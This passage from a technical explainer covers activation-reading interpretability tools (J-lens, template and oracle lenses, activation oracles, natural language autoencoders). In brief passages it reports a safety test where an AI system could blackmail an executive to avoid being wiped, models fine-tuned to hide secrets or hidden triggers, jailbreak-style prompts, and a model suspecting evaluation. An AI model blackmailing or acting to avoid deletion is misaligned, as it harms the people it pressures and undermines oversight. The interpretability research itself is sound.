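The standard J-lens averages over 1,000 sequences of 128 tokens. For Sonnet 4.5, the researchers take derivatives of the second-to-last layer because including the last layer sometimes added noise. Each sequence requires one backward pass (the calculation that also supplies derivatives in training) for every number in an activation, so a model the size of Qwen3-8B needs 4,096 passes per sequence. But a J-lens built from ten sequences still beat the two older lenses. Nanda's group built one from four sequences for a 397-billion-parameter Qwen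 model in about an hour on eight H200 chips.

In one example, the researchers told Sonnet 4.5 to work out 3² − 2 in its head while copying a sentence about a painting that hung "crookedly". They read the activation in the middle of that word. The top tokens were "arithmetic" and "math" in earlier layers, then "nine", then "seven", although none of the arithmetic appeared in the output. In the last few layers, the top token was "edly", the rest of the word the model was copying.

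### Comparing the three lenses

For a broader comparison, Gurnee and colleagues wrote six kinds of prompt that require a known intermediate concept that is neither in the prompt nor the next token. Some are questions with an unstated middle step, such as Mars. Others are sums, misspelled words, questions in other languages, rhymes, and short passages that suggest a concept without naming it. A lens succeeds on a prompt if the concept is among its top k tokens at any layer, and the score combines the results for a range of k.

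The J-lens scored highest on all six kinds. Its lead over the logit lens was modest for the hidden-step questions and the suggestive passages, and large for the rest. The tuned lens came last and found almost nothing in the rhymes and suggestive passages, where the researchers read activations at a newline or a full stop. The tuned lens predicts the next token, which at those positions has little to do with the concept.

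A lens can name a concept correctly and still give a direction that the model doesn't use. The researchers therefore removed each lens's direction for the intermediate concept and measured how much the output probabilities changed. On the hidden-step questions, removing the J-lens direction changed them about twice as much as removing either of the other two. The J-lens was the worst of the three at predicting the model's next token, which fits its purpose of showing steps before the answer.

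In roughly the first third of the model, most of the J-lens's readouts make no sense. Gurnee and colleagues don't know whether this is because of the lens or because those layers don't yet contain anything for it to read. Results from a variant called the R-lens, which differs only in how it calculates the derivatives, suggest that the lens is at least partly responsible. *J-lens / R-lens / Template-lens artifacts*, a public collection with matched pairs of the two lenses for eight open models, reports that the R-lens gives cleaner readouts in early layers. Some of the J-lens's lists from later layers are also unintelligible, and the original study doesn't measure how often.

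### What the J-lens leaves out

J-lens vectors are directions in the same space as SAE features. An SAE learns its directions by reconstructing activations, while the J-lens computes exactly one direction per token, based on the direction's effect on the output. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that if activations are sums of many sparse features, as the superposition hypothesis holds, the J-lens vectors are the subset of feature directions that correspond to tokens.

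This subset covers only a small part of an activation. The researchers approximate an activation by a sum of up to about 25 J-lens vectors, each with a positive strength, and call the set of all such sums the J-space. At every layer, the closest point in the J-space accounted for at most 10% of the activations' variance. The SAEs that Bhalla and colleagues trained on Gemma 2 2B explained about 75%, although the models and methods differ too much for an exact comparison.

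The J-space part of an activation is small but strongly affects what the model can report. In one experiment, Sonnet 4.5 had to think of an item in a category, such as a sport, and then name it. The researchers took a vector for each item from the model's activations when it was asked about that item, and split the vector into a part in the J-space and a remainder. The J-space part made up 6–7% of the variance. Swapping that part for another item's put the new item among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials. Swapping the remainders, scaled to the same size, did so in 5%, and swapping the J-lens vectors themselves did so in 88%.

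However, the model can use information that never appears in the J-lens readout. When a passage required an adjective next, Sonnet 4.5 wrote one, but neither "adjective" nor "adj" was among the top ten tokens at any position. When the researchers asked which part of speech would come next, related tokens appeared at three positions in the same passage. A word's absence from the readout is therefore weak evidence that the model lacks the information.

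Researchers can apply the J-lens to an SAE feature's direction instead of to an activation. Unlike the usual list of promoted tokens, the result includes the average effect of the later layers, so it might be clearer for features in a model's middle layers.

Nanda expects SAEs to capture more of the important concepts than the J-lens, but also many more unimportant ones. He recommends using the J-lens to generate hypotheses about a model's behaviour, but expects it to produce many false positives.

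### A partial replication on Qwen

Nanda, Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia repeated several of the experiments on Qwen 3.6 27B, using a J-lens built from 25 sequences. Their results support the method but are weaker than those for Claude. With the lens, they found the intermediate concepts for questions in other languages and for misspelled words. Swapping J-lens vectors had only a weak effect on what the model reported. The rhyme and arithmetic tests failed, which the researchers say may be because they made mistakes or because the model is less capable.

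The hidden-step questions gave an ambiguous result in Qwen. Swapping the intermediate concept changed the answer, as in the original study, but swapping the answer itself always worked better. If the directions for "France" and "Paris" overlap, swapping France for another country also swaps part of Paris, so the answer could change even if the model never used France as a step. In Sonnet 4.5, swapping the intermediate concept was clearly more effective than swapping the answer at the layers where one would expect the model to use that concept, and overlap can't explain this. Nanda suspects that the questions for Qwen were too easy.

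### Why longer words are a problem

The J-lens has one vector per token, so its vocabulary is fixed, like an SAE's dictionary, but many common concepts take more than one token to write. In a safety test where an AI system could blackmail an executive, the J-lens returned "black" and "ext". Gurnee and colleagues also used a question whose hidden step was photosynthesis, and the lens's closest result was "phot". Prompt injection appears as "prompt" and "injection", separate entries that the reader has to connect.

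How much the one-token limit matters depends on the model's vocabulary. Qwen's includes single Chinese tokens for whole phrases, such as 什么意思 ("what meaning") and 这句话 ("this sentence"). Nanda and his collaborators found these tokens near the top of J-lens lists after ambiguous text, including puns, crossword clues and lines of poetry. When they steered Qwen away from the tokens, it recognized the pun, rhyme or wordplay less often across six prompts. For example, given "A boiled egg every morning is hard to beat", Qwen normally pointed out the pun, but after steering it praised the nutritional value of eggs. The result is preliminary, because the researchers chose prompts on which the tokens were prominent, and removing the tokens' directions instead of steering against them had little effect. If a model trained mainly on English has a similar concept, the J-lens would have no single token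 for it.

It is hard to give the J-lens a vector for a longer word because a model writes one token at a time. The probability of "photosynthesis" has two parts:

log P(photosynthesis) = log P("phot") + log P(rest, given "phot")

The model can calculate the first term from the existing text, but it can calculate the second only after someone adds "phot" and runs the model again. To get a derivative for the whole word, a researcher would have to do this across many texts, then repeat the work for every other word. Single tokens avoid this problem because W_U has a row for each of them and one set of derivatives works for them all. Averaging the scores of a word's separate tokens takes less computation, but it didn't help in the researchers' tests.

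### Building a template for each word

The template lens avoids these derivatives by using the activation just before a word, which exists no matter how many tokens the word has. Gurnee and colleagues started with a list of about 12,700 common words. For each word w, they asked Claude to write short passages that end just before w would naturally appear. The passages vary in topic and style and never contain w.

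They run these passages through the model and average the activations at the last position to get a mean μ_w for each word w and layer. These means have a lot in common because every passage is text about to continue with some word. Subtracting the mean μ for the other words from μ_w leaves what is distinctive about w.

The next step, whitening, corrects for the fact that activations vary much more in some directions than in others. The complete formula for the template is

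t_w = (Σ + λI)⁻¹ (μ_w − μ)

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations, I is the identity matrix, and λ is a small number that keeps the calculation stable. Suppose an activation has two unrelated numbers with variances 100 and 1, and the passages for w shift their averages by 5 and 1. The difference (5, 1) points mostly along the first number. But a shift of 5 is only half a standard deviation there, while a shift of 1 is a full standard deviation for the second number. Whitening divides each shift by the variance, ignoring λ, and gives (0.05, 1). The template therefore depends almost entirely on the second number, which is the better guide to whether w comes next.

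The connection to the J-lens comes from a result in statistics called Stein's lemma. If activations x follow a normal distribution with mean μ and covariance Σ, then for any smooth function g

average gradient of g(x) = Σ⁻¹ × average of g(x)(x − μ)

Let g(x) be the probability that w comes next. The left side is then close to what the J-lens computes for a single token. Suppose a share p of the passages lead to w, and the model gives w probability 1 in those and 0 in the others. The average on the right is then p(μ_w − μ), so the whole right side is a multiple of the template, apart from λ. In practice, activations don't follow a normal distribution and the probability of w depends on more than one activation, so the lemma explains why the two lenses might behave alike but doesn't guarantee that they will.

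### Template results by word length

In the blackmail test, the template lens returned "blackmail" where the J-lens had returned "black". On the other question, it put "photosynthesis" near the top of its list. Gurnee and colleagues compared the lenses on 126 questions with a hidden middle step of one to four tokens. A lens succeeded if the step was in its top ten. The J-lens did well on single-token words but got sharply worse as words became longer, while the template lens did about equally well at every length.

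The researchers also tested whether swapping two concepts in an activation changes the model's answer. They measured how much of each concept's direction the activation contained, then swapped the two amounts and left everything else unchanged. For example, an activation with 6 units of Tchaikovsky and 1 of Beethoven would end up with 1 and 6. The model normally answers "Russian" when asked for the nationality of the composer of *Swan Lake* and *The Nutcracker*, but it answered "German" after this swap. The opposite swap also changed the answer to a question about Beethoven. Swapping the J-lens vectors for "tch" and "beeth", the first tokens of the names, changed neither answer.

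The swaps followed the same pattern as the readouts across 112 pairs of concepts, 59 of them with names longer than one token. The two lenses were about equal for single-token concepts. The template lens was slightly worse at readouts and slightly better at swaps, but the order reversed on another set of 50 single-token concepts.

These tests show that templates work for longer words when the right word is on the list, but they don't measure how often a model uses a concept missing from the list. The template lens enlarges the vocabulary but is still limited to it, and it still outputs a list of separate items.

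Like the tuned lens, the template lens sometimes gives the answer too early and misses the step before it. Both methods learn what usually accompanies an output rather than what causes it. In the final layer, the J-lens reliably shows the next token, but when the model's next word was on the template lens's list, it appeared in the top ten only 67% of the time. A few words also ranked near the top for many unrelated texts, and the researchers simply removed them. Each word needs a few hundred runs of the model, so the full list needs millions.

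Others have since built template lenses for Qwen 3.6 27B. The largest in *J-lens / R-lens / Template-lens artifacts* has 13,731 entries, including "ice cream", "New Zealand" and "what this means". The last is close to what Nanda's group had found in Chinese. *Template lens* (2026), an anonymous release, began with only 12 words and reports the same pattern by word length, though a list that short is a weak test.

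### Generating phrases with the oracle lens

There are too many four-word phrases to list in advance and write passages for each, so the oracle lens, which Gurnee and colleagues built for the smaller model Claude Haiku 4.5, uses two extra models. The first, a reconstructor, learns to turn a phrase into a template vector by training on phrases from the assistant's replies, paired with their templates. It can then produce a vector for a phrase that has no template of its own.

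The second model, the oracle, receives an activation and writes a set of phrases. The researchers train it by reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs that score well. To score a set, they turn each phrase pᵢ into a vector r(pᵢ) and look for the best approximation of the activation:

x ≈ a₁r(p₁) + a₂r(p₂) + … + a_K r(p_K), with no aᵢ below zero

The more of the activation's variance this sum explains, the higher the reward. The reconstructor stays fixed during this stage, so it can't adapt to odd phrases the oracle might produce. A natural language autoencoder, by contrast, trains both parts together.

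On new conversations, the phrases explained an average of 31% of the variance of whitened activations. This isn't comparable with the 10% for the J-space or the 75% for SAEs, because whitening gives directions in which activations barely vary as much weight as those in which they vary a lot.

A typical reading consists of ten phrases of four tokens each. In the blackmail test, the phrases at the word "as" in an email's sign-off included "blackmail him by revealing", "expose his affair and" and "personal leverage over him". Another test used a program that changes a dictionary (a table of keys and values) while looping over it. Just before the line that returns the result, the oracle's output included "delete keys while iterating" and "TypeError: dictionary changed", which identify the fault and the error it causes. The researchers present only nine such prompts, so we don't know how often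 the phrases are wrong.

The oracle lens largely removes the vocabulary limit, since it can produce phrases that nobody listed beforehand. It also partly removes the relation limit, because a phrase can show how its words are connected. "Expose his affair" shows what would happen to the affair, whereas a J-lens list containing "spider", "legs" and "eight" doesn't show how the three are related. But a list of ten phrases still doesn't show how the phrases relate to each other, or whether exposing the affair is a plan, a fear or a description of someone else's behaviour.

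### Comments at punctuation marks

The reading still depends heavily on the token's position. At most tokens, the oracle's phrases are guesses about the upcoming text. For example, after "for k" in a program, it wrote the rest of the line. At full stops, newlines and the tags that close a message, the phrases are more often comments on the situation. In the blackmail test, one email announces that someone will wipe the AI system. At the email's timestamp, the oracle wrote "This would be equivalent to my own deletion", whereas the model itself would have continued with "2 hours ago".

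Gurnee and colleagues think the difference lies in the activations, because the oracle's training rewards reconstruction in the same way at every position. This agrees with the earlier finding that full stops hold summary information about the preceding sentence. Nanda's group also found their Chinese phrase tokens more often at punctuation than elsewhere. The first-person wording is less reliable because the reconstructor learned from phrases in the assistant's replies, so "my own deletion" may partly reflect the style of those phrases. Punctuation marks are a good place to start exploring a text, but a comment found there describes only what that one activation contains.

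### An open oracle lens on faulty code

A developer has released oracle lenses for Qwen 3.6 27B, so others can try the method on an open model. According to *Oracle Lens*, eight phrases from these lenses explain between 15% and 19% of the variance of new activations, while the phrases used in training explain 48%, which is the ceiling. Increasing the training set from 10,000 examples to 200,000 raised the figure only from 15.7% to 17.9%. Both the recipe and the model differ from Anthropic's, so these results provide little evidence about whether the original 31% would replicate elsewhere.

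*What one activation says about a silent bug* (2026) tests another version of this lens on short programs with mistakes. Qwen reads a program without being asked anything, and the lens produces ten readings from one activation at the end of the file. The test only includes programs for which Qwen can predict the faulty result when asked. Almost all of them also passed a check that Qwen doesn't mention the mistake when it continues the file. Each program is paired with a corrected version to measure how often the lens reports a problem that isn't there.

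The best result came from a program that starts with a stock of 10, ships three orders of 4 and prints −2, although no negative number appears in the code. Nine of the ten readings gave a negative result, one of them exactly −2, while readings for the corrected version of the program gave positive numbers. At the same position, the logit lens returned "Negative" and the J-lens returned only blank space and an end-of-text marker. In a second program, six of ten readings correctly gave a negative total, but that program contains the number −3, so the lens may have picked up the minus sign from the code.

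The lens missed most other mistakes. In a program that reports a battery charge of 104%, no reading referred to a value above 100. The lens also missed a condition that charges shipping to the wrong customers, and it found almost nothing in languages other than Python. No reading for any program showed why the mistake happened. On the corrected programs, the false alarm rate was only 0.5%.

The report treats the misses as failures of the lens, because Qwen could work out the wrong result when asked. But Qwen did so in a separate run, after reading the question. The run that supplied the activation didn't include the question, so the model may not have calculated the 104 at all. The adjective experiment on Sonnet 4.5 shows how much a question can change what a lens finds in the same text. Reading the activation again with the question placed before the program would help separate the two explanations.

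## How to read an activation as sentences

A reader given a list of phrases has to work out how they fit together. A verbalizer, a language model that takes an activation as input and describes it in ordinary sentences, can state those connections. Verbalizers are hard to train because nobody has a collection of activations with correct descriptions. Some researchers therefore skip the training. Others train the verbalizer on questions whose answers they have set in advance, or judge a description by whether another model can rebuild the activation from it.

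### Inserting an activation into a prompt

A language model turns activations into text whenever it runs, so it might be able to describe one of its own. Two methods from 2024, SelfIE (Chen, Vondrick and Mao) and Patchscopes (Ghandeharioun and colleagues), use this idea by putting an activation into a prompt in place of a word. For example, to read the activation at "bank" in a sentence about a river, a researcher runs the model on that sentence and saves the activation. The researcher then runs the model on a second prompt, such as "In one sentence, X means", and replaces the vector at X with the saved activation. The text the model generates after this prompt is the reading.

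These methods need no training, and each placeholder holds the activation from one position. Their weakness is that the model has never processed such a vector in such a place, which Barez and colleagues consider inherent in Patchscopes-style methods. This mismatch may be largest at the model's input. Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) note in *Building Better Activation Oracles* that vectors at the very start of the residual stream point in quite different directions from later ones, while directions change much less between later layers. They suspect this is why inserting an activation after the second layer works better than at the input.

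Untrained models make poor verbalizers in practice. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) tested such models on seven yes-or-no tasks, such as identifying the topic of a news story, and the models did about as well as guessing. The researchers think this reflects sensitivity to prompt format more than a real inability.

### Questions with known answers

In *LatentQA*, Pan, Chen and Steinhardt (2024) fine-tune a model to answer open-ended questions about activations, much as others train models to answer questions about images. Each training example consists of activations, a question and an answer. To get correct answers, the researchers give the target model (the one under study) an instruction that determines how it behaves, such as to talk like a pirate. The answer to "What is the assistant's tone?" then follows from the instruction. A commercial language model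 writes the instructions, questions and answers.

The activations come from every position in a segment of the conversation, which can be the instruction, the user's message, or the user's message together with the reply. The user's message alone is the hardest input because it doesn't mention pirates. The verbalizer can answer correctly only if attention has carried information about the instruction into the message's activations. When the input includes the reply, the verbalizer can infer the answer from the pirate talk.

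Tests of verbalizers trained this way gave mixed results. Karvonen and colleagues trained some on this dataset alone and found them about as good as the best earlier interpretability tools at extracting secrets from specially trained models. But they also cite a test by Li and colleagues, using facts about invented people, in which such verbalizers did only slightly better than chance, a difference that was not statistically significant. Bauer and colleagues blame the dataset because they think activations often lack the details needed to answer its questions, so training on it may teach a verbalizer to guess.

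### Activation oracles

Karvonen and colleagues aim for a verbalizer, which they call an activation oracle, that can answer any question about an activation. They keep the questions about instructions and add two other kinds of training data. One is seven existing classification datasets turned into questions such as "Is this statement true?". In the other, which needs no labels, the oracle receives the activations of 1 to 20 consecutive tokens and has to write up to 20 tokens that came just before or just after them. This works with any text, so the researchers could generate as many examples as they wanted. The full training set has about a million examples.

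The oracle's prompt contains a layer number, one placeholder for each activation, and a question. After the second layer, the researchers add the activation v to the vector h at its placeholder:

h′ = h + ‖h‖ × v/‖v‖

If h is (3, 4), which has length 5, and v is (0, 200), then v/‖v‖ is (0, 1), and adding 5 times this to h gives (3, 9). An activation of (0, 2) would give the same result, so the oracle receives the activation's direction but not its length. This lets one oracle read vectors of very different sizes, including activations from different layers and the difference between two activations.

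The main tests used target models that concealed information. One test used 20 copies of Gemma 2 9B that other researchers had fine-tuned to help a user guess a secret word without ever stating it. The oracle, trained only on activations from ordinary models, received activations from prompts that didn't contain the word. It named the word in 21% of cases, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability tool. In another test, a Llama model followed hidden instructions, and the oracle identified them in 59% of cases, compared with 52% for the best earlier tool. But in one of the three secret-keeping tests, a method that used no activations did better than the oracle.

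For these tests, the oracle received the activations of the whole prompt. On the secret-word test, giving it a single activation instead could improve the results, perhaps because one position contains the word and the others mainly add noise.

Karvonen and colleagues also fine-tuned models on the biographies of 100 invented people. They gave a model only a sentence with a person's name, then asked the oracle for facts such as that person's favourite food or sport. On the open models, accuracy rose from about 5% without training to about 14% with the full dataset. The low score is hard to interpret because the activations may not contain most of these facts. On a related dataset, even linear classifiers trained for the purpose reached only 25%.

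To separate the effects of variety and quantity, the researchers trained oracles for Qwen3-8B on 400,000 examples, with and without the text-prediction task. Including the task improved most scores, even though it meant using fewer labelled questions. Training on all one million examples improved the results further.

An oracle always gives an answer because it isn't trained to express doubt. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* reports that the answers are often too vague to be proved wrong, and that oracles confidently make up details when pressed to be specific.

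### A list of concepts behind the answer

An oracle's answer doesn't show which part of the activation it came from. Huang, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Concept Decoders*, address this by placing a sparse list of concepts between the activations and the verbalizer. Their encoder has 32,768 concepts and keeps the 16 strongest at each position:

a′ = W_emb TopK(W_enc a + b)

This is almost the same calculation as in a TopK SAE. An SAE's decoder returns a reconstruction, but W_emb produces a vector a′ that is given to a copy of the target model in place of a token. This copy, called the decoder, answers the question. The encoder doesn't receive the question, so its list has to be useful for many questions.

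In the first stage of training, the researchers cut web text into passages of 48 tokens. The target model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, reads the first 32. The encoder turns the activations of tokens 17 to 32 into concepts, and the decoder learns to predict the last 16 tokens from them. The decoder therefore receives at most 16 × 16 = 256 entries from the activations. In the second stage, the encoder stays fixed and the decoder learns to answer questions about what the target model assumes about a user, such as the user's employment.

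With enough training, the concept decoder was about as accurate on new questions of this kind as a verbalizer that received the full activations. Replacing the encoder with an ordinary SAE gave poor results, which suggests that features chosen for reconstructing activations aren't the best ones for predicting text. The list lost information in some cases. One test used prompts that trick the model into giving dangerous instructions, and measured how often the decoder recognized the danger. For one of the three tricks, giving the decoder the full activations instead of the list more than tripled its success rate.

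In simulation tests of their labels, the concepts did at least as well as features from SAEs trained on the same data with 16 active features. SAEs with 50 active features did worse than the concepts at first but overtook them with more training. When the researchers added a known concept, such as denim or oceans, to an activation, an SAE's list contained more directly relevant features than the concept decoder's. An SAE may therefore still be better for someone who mainly wants the list.

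### Rebuilding the activation from the text

Training on questions limits a verbalizer to topics on which researchers can arrange to know the answer. In May 2026, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, published a method that needs no such answers. If a description captures what an activation contains, another model should be able to rebuild the activation from it. Their natural language autoencoder (NLA) consists of a verbalizer V, which turns an activation h into a text z, and a reconstructor R, which turns z back into an activation. Training minimizes

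average of ‖h − R(z)‖², where z is a text sampled from V(h)

The average covers activations from a large collection of text and the descriptions the verbalizer might write for each. An NLA is similar to an SAE, but it represents an activation with a passage of English instead of feature strengths.

Both parts start as copies of the target model, so Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) uses three copies, including the frozen original that supplies the activations. The verbalizer receives a fixed prompt that asks for four or five snippets of text describing a vector. One token of the prompt is a placeholder, and the activation replaces that token's starting vector. The researchers first scale the activation to a fixed length, much longer than a normal starting vector. They suspect the extra length helps the activation pass through the early layers almost unchanged and reach layers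 that can interpret it.

The reconstructor keeps only the model's layers up to the one the activation came from. It reads a short prompt that presents the description as a summary of a text. The reconstruction is the activation at the prompt's last token, after applying a learned linear map and a constant. This design uses what the model can already do, since reading a good summary of a text should leave it in a state somewhat like the one the text produced.

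### A warm start on summaries

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues start the two copies with ordinary supervised training on text summaries. Without it, the verbalizer's first descriptions would be nonsense, because it has never received a middle-layer activation as input, and the reconstructor would have to learn from that nonsense.

Each training example is made by cutting a passage off at a random point and saving the target model's activation at the last token. Claude Opus 4.5 is then prompted to summarize the four or five features of the passage that a language model would use to predict what comes next. For example, one passage about Korean history stops mid-title at "Annals of the Jos". Claude's summary mentions the historical style, the account of a political purge, and the need to finish the name of the Joseon dynasty. The verbalizer learns to produce the summary from the activation,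 and the reconstructor learns to produce the activation from the summary.

This usually gives a fraction of variance explained (FVE) of 0.3 to 0.4. But Claude wrote the summaries from the text without access to the activations, so at this stage the verbalizer learns to write plausible commentary on the text. The researchers acknowledge that this introduces unknown biases. The verbalizer also keeps the style of the summaries, short paragraphs with topic headings, through the rest of training.

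### Reinforcement learning and regression

After the warm start, training no longer needs summaries. At each step, the verbalizer describes a batch of activations, and the two models learn from the results in different ways.

For the reconstructor, this is ordinary regression. It receives the descriptions as inputs and the original activations as targets, and gradient descent reduces the squared error. The verbalizer can't learn like this, because its output is a series of separate word choices. A word can't change by a tiny amount, so the error has no slope that leads back through the text to the verbalizer's weights. The researchers use reinforcement learning instead, with the reward

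r = −‖h − R(z)‖²

For the open models, training uses an algorithm called GRPO, which samples several descriptions of the same activation and compares their reconstruction errors. Suppose three descriptions lead to errors of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5. The average is 0.4, so training makes the first description more likely and the third less likely, and has little effect on the second. The reconstructor is used in this calculation only to score the descriptions, and is itself updated in parallel.

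Nothing in this reward requires the text to be readable. The two models could develop a private code in which strings of odd tokens stand for directions in activation space. In some early runs without the warm start, the descriptions turned into garbled text while the FVE went on rising. The warm start helps to prevent this because the verbalizer begins with readable text. A second safeguard is a penalty based on KL divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. In reinforcement learning of this kind, the penalty usually compares the model's word probabilities with those of its starting version:

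total reward = r − β × KL(current verbalizer, starting verbalizer)

A larger β keeps the writing closer to the summaries but leaves less freedom to improve the reconstruction.

The researchers also take the logarithm of the error in the reward. They added this step because a few very long activations in Gemma 3 27B caused extreme errors. They now scale all activations to the same length, so the logarithm is no longer needed for that purpose. In informal tests, removing it slowed training but gave much better writing at the same FVE.

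The finished NLAs reach an FVE of 0.6 to 0.8. FVE grows roughly with the logarithm of the number of training steps, so each doubling of the steps adds about the same amount.

A higher FVE could come with less useful descriptions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked this on three Claude models, using five tests where they could predict what the activation should contain. Scores rose during training, sometimes only slightly. On one classification test, the NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 improved from 83% to 86%, so most of its accuracy on that test came from the warm start. The writing got steadily worse during training, and confabulations (false claims about the text) remained common.

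### An independent version

Chalnev independently developed nearly the same method in *Cycle Consistent Activation Oracles*. According to Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, it also uses a verbalizer, a reconstructor, a supervised warm start, and reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. They add that Roger and Greenblatt proposed a similar design in 2023.

Chalnev's interim report is more cautious. It says the descriptions are often plausible but very lossy, and are usually guesses about the text around the activation rather than good descriptions of the activation itself. Some of this is to be expected from any method of this type, because if the activation depends mostly on the nearby text, a good guess about that text is an efficient way to reconstruct the activation.

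### Descriptions without a question

Unlike an activation oracle, an NLA doesn't need a question. This is useful at the start of an investigation, when a researcher doesn't yet know what to ask. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also consider an unprompted statement stronger evidence, because a question can suggest its own answer. If an oracle is asked whether the model represents the user as Russian, the answer can be yes simply because that sounds plausible.

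A question directs the reading to one property, which a general description might omit. The researchers therefore fine-tuned the NLA's verbalizer on the questions and answers from Pan and colleagues. The fine-tuned verbalizer did better than a model with no earlier training on activations. But more reinforcement learning didn't consistently help, and a model that had first learned to reproduce the preceding text from an activation was often just as good and took less compute to train. Simple rephrasing changed the scores of all these question-answering models by up to 10%.

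### What sentences can express

A verbalizer builds its text from tokens instead of choosing from a fixed list, so it can describe a concept that has no short name and that no researcher anticipated. This largely removes the vocabulary limit, although language still has to be able to express the concept. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues mention a hidden trigger trained into a model as a possible exception. The model might respond to the trigger without being able to describe it, while a method that works directly on the activations could still detect it.

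An NLA can also ease the relation limit. An SAE's decoder only adds up feature directions, but an NLA's reconstructor is a language model that processes words in order, so "The dog bit the man" and "The man bit the dog" can lead to different reconstructions. If the original activations for these two sentences differ, the reward can favour the description with the right biter. But if the difference is small, the reward will favour that description only weakly, and training may not correct descriptions with the wrong biter.

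The concept decoder of Huang and colleagues can read the same activations as sentences and as labeled concepts. The researchers gave Llama 50 harmful requests, such as one for instructions to build a bomb, and asked the decoder whether the assistant was more concerned about the user or itself. In about half of its answers, the decoder gave legal liability as the reason for refusing. For 48 of the 50 requests, one of the most active concepts had a label mentioning legal contexts and responsibility.

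A list containing that concept doesn't show whose responsibility is involved. The user might be breaking the law, the request might mention a court, or the assistant might fear the consequences of answering. The decoder's sentence gives only one of these interpretations, so it is more informative than the list but also more likely to be wrong. Huang and colleagues treat the concept as independent support for the sentence, but the concept's label also includes full stops. If the requests ended in full stops, the concept could have been active for that reason alone. Harmless requests with the same punctuation would be a useful comparison.

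In a similar example, the first line of a rhyming couplet ends in "grab it". At the end of that line, the NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 wrote several paragraphs describing, among other things, a playful verse, probably about a rabbit that steals or eats carrots. The "Rabbit" feature that researchers found in an older Claude model gives only the rhyme word, while the NLA's description also connects the rabbit with the carrots and the kind of poem.

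### Many words about one position

The verbalizer in an NLA receives the activation from one token position and writes a description of about 500 tokens. However long the description is, it can still only cover information that has reached that position.

The effect appeared in a safety test in which Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes wrote that it suspected it was being tested. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran the NLA on 50 random tokens from each response, which could be thousands of tokens long. The NLA's descriptions mentioned the suspicion in fewer responses than the model's own text did. The random tokens usually missed the short passage where the model expressed it, and the descriptions didn't mention it even at tokens right next to that passage.

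Reading every position isn't a practical solution for long texts. For the chatbot's 351-token outline on car safety, an NLA would write

351 × 500 = 175,500

tokens of description, about as much as a long novel. The reader would then have to decide which of the 351 descriptions matter and whether they agree, just as with lists of features.

### Reading several positions at once

Activation oracles can take several activations in one prompt, and Bauer and colleagues measured how much this helps. They asked oracles why Qwen3-8B was about to backtrack in its reasoning. The reason may depend on information spread over dozens of tokens. The original oracle scored an average of 1.26 out of 5 for correctness when it received only the last activation, and 2.10 when it received the last 50. Qwen3-8B was given the same question and the full text, and the oracle did as well as Qwen3-8B with about 20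 activations and better with 50.

They also found that the number of invented details fell roughly in proportion to the number of activations given to the oracle. They suggest that the relevant information is often spread across positions, so an oracle with only one activation has to guess more.

However, 50 activations also make it easier to recover the words at those positions. The oracle could then answer from those words without using anything else in the model's internal state. The oracle's higher score than Qwen3-8B's doesn't rule this out, because only the oracle had been trained to answer questions. It would be fairer to compare the oracle with another copy of the model trained on the text alone. Bauer and colleagues tried this once, early in their project, and got similar performance, but they don't consider the result reliable.

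Their improved oracle also reads several layers. The original training used activations from 25%, 50% or 75% of the way through the model. In their tests, the best single layer was about 62% of the way through, and reading five neighbouring layers together worked better still. The largest improvement came from new training questions. To write them, Claude Sonnet 4.6 splits a passage of the target model's own reasoning in two and asks about the second part. Each question has to be hard to answer from the text of the first part, but plausibly answerable from its activations. Together, the changes raised the score on the researchers' benchmark from 0.244 to 0.435, on a scale where guessing scores 0. They call the gains in capability marginal, but found the new oracle less vague and easier to use.

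These oracles overcome the one-token limit when a researcher has a question to ask. Describing a span without a question would require something like an NLA that takes several activations, or their average, as input. The turn averages that Der and colleagues used for SAEs would fit into the verbalizer's placeholder, but the verbalizer and the reconstructor would need training to handle them.

### The cost of a reading

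| Method | Positions per reading | Training |
|---|---|---|
| SelfIE, Patchscopes | One per placeholder | None |
| LatentQA | A whole segment of a conversation | Questions with known answers |
| Activation oracle (Karvonen and colleagues) | One to a whole prompt | 10 H100 GPU-hours for an 8-billion-parameter model |
| Concept decoder | 16 in the first stage, then a whole message | 72 million tokens of web text, then questions |
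| Activation oracle (Bauer and colleagues) | At least 20 in most tests | 50 million tokens |
| NLA | One | About 580 H100 GPU-hours of reinforcement learning for a 27-billion-parameter model |

The NLA figure is for Gemma 3 27B. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used 16 GPUs for a day and a half to raise the FVE from 0.38 to 0.71, not counting the warm start. Training an oracle for the larger Llama 3.3 70B took 90 hours on H200 GPUs, which are newer and more capable. Several NLAs for open models are available, so researchers who study those models don't have to train their own.

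Reading an activation as sentences takes much more computation than encoding it with a sparse autoencoder. Encoding one Qwen3-8B activation with a dictionary of 65,000 features takes about 270 million multiplications. Generating a token takes roughly one multiplication per parameter, so a verbalizer the same size as Qwen3-8B needs about 4 trillion to write 500 tokens, or 15,000 times as many. An oracle can answer a yes-or-no question with a single token, which takes far less computation, although adding more positions and layers lengthens the prompt. Reading 50 positions at five layers, for example, requires 250 placeholders.

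Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say that reading every token with an NLA is practical only up to about ten thousand tokens, and they rule it out for monitoring a model throughout its training. SAEs or linear classifiers might use little enough compute for such monitoring. On a long transcript, a researcher could use one of them to find the positions worth reading and run the NLA only there.

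## How to check a written description against the activation

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) can rebuild an activation well from a description that is partly or even mostly false. This follows from how its two parts learn:

1. Training rewards only a small distance between the activation h and the reconstruction R(z). Nothing in the reward compares the description z with the text, or with what the model does next.
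2. The reconstructor R learns from the verbalizer's own writing. If the verbalizer mentions King Jungjong whenever a text is about Korean court records, R learns to turn his name into the activation typical of such records, even for passages that never mention him.
3. A false phrase can therefore be as useful as a true one, as long as the verbalizer uses it consistently for the same kind of activation.
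4. An isolated mistake costs little, because changing one word in a long description hardly moves the reconstruction.

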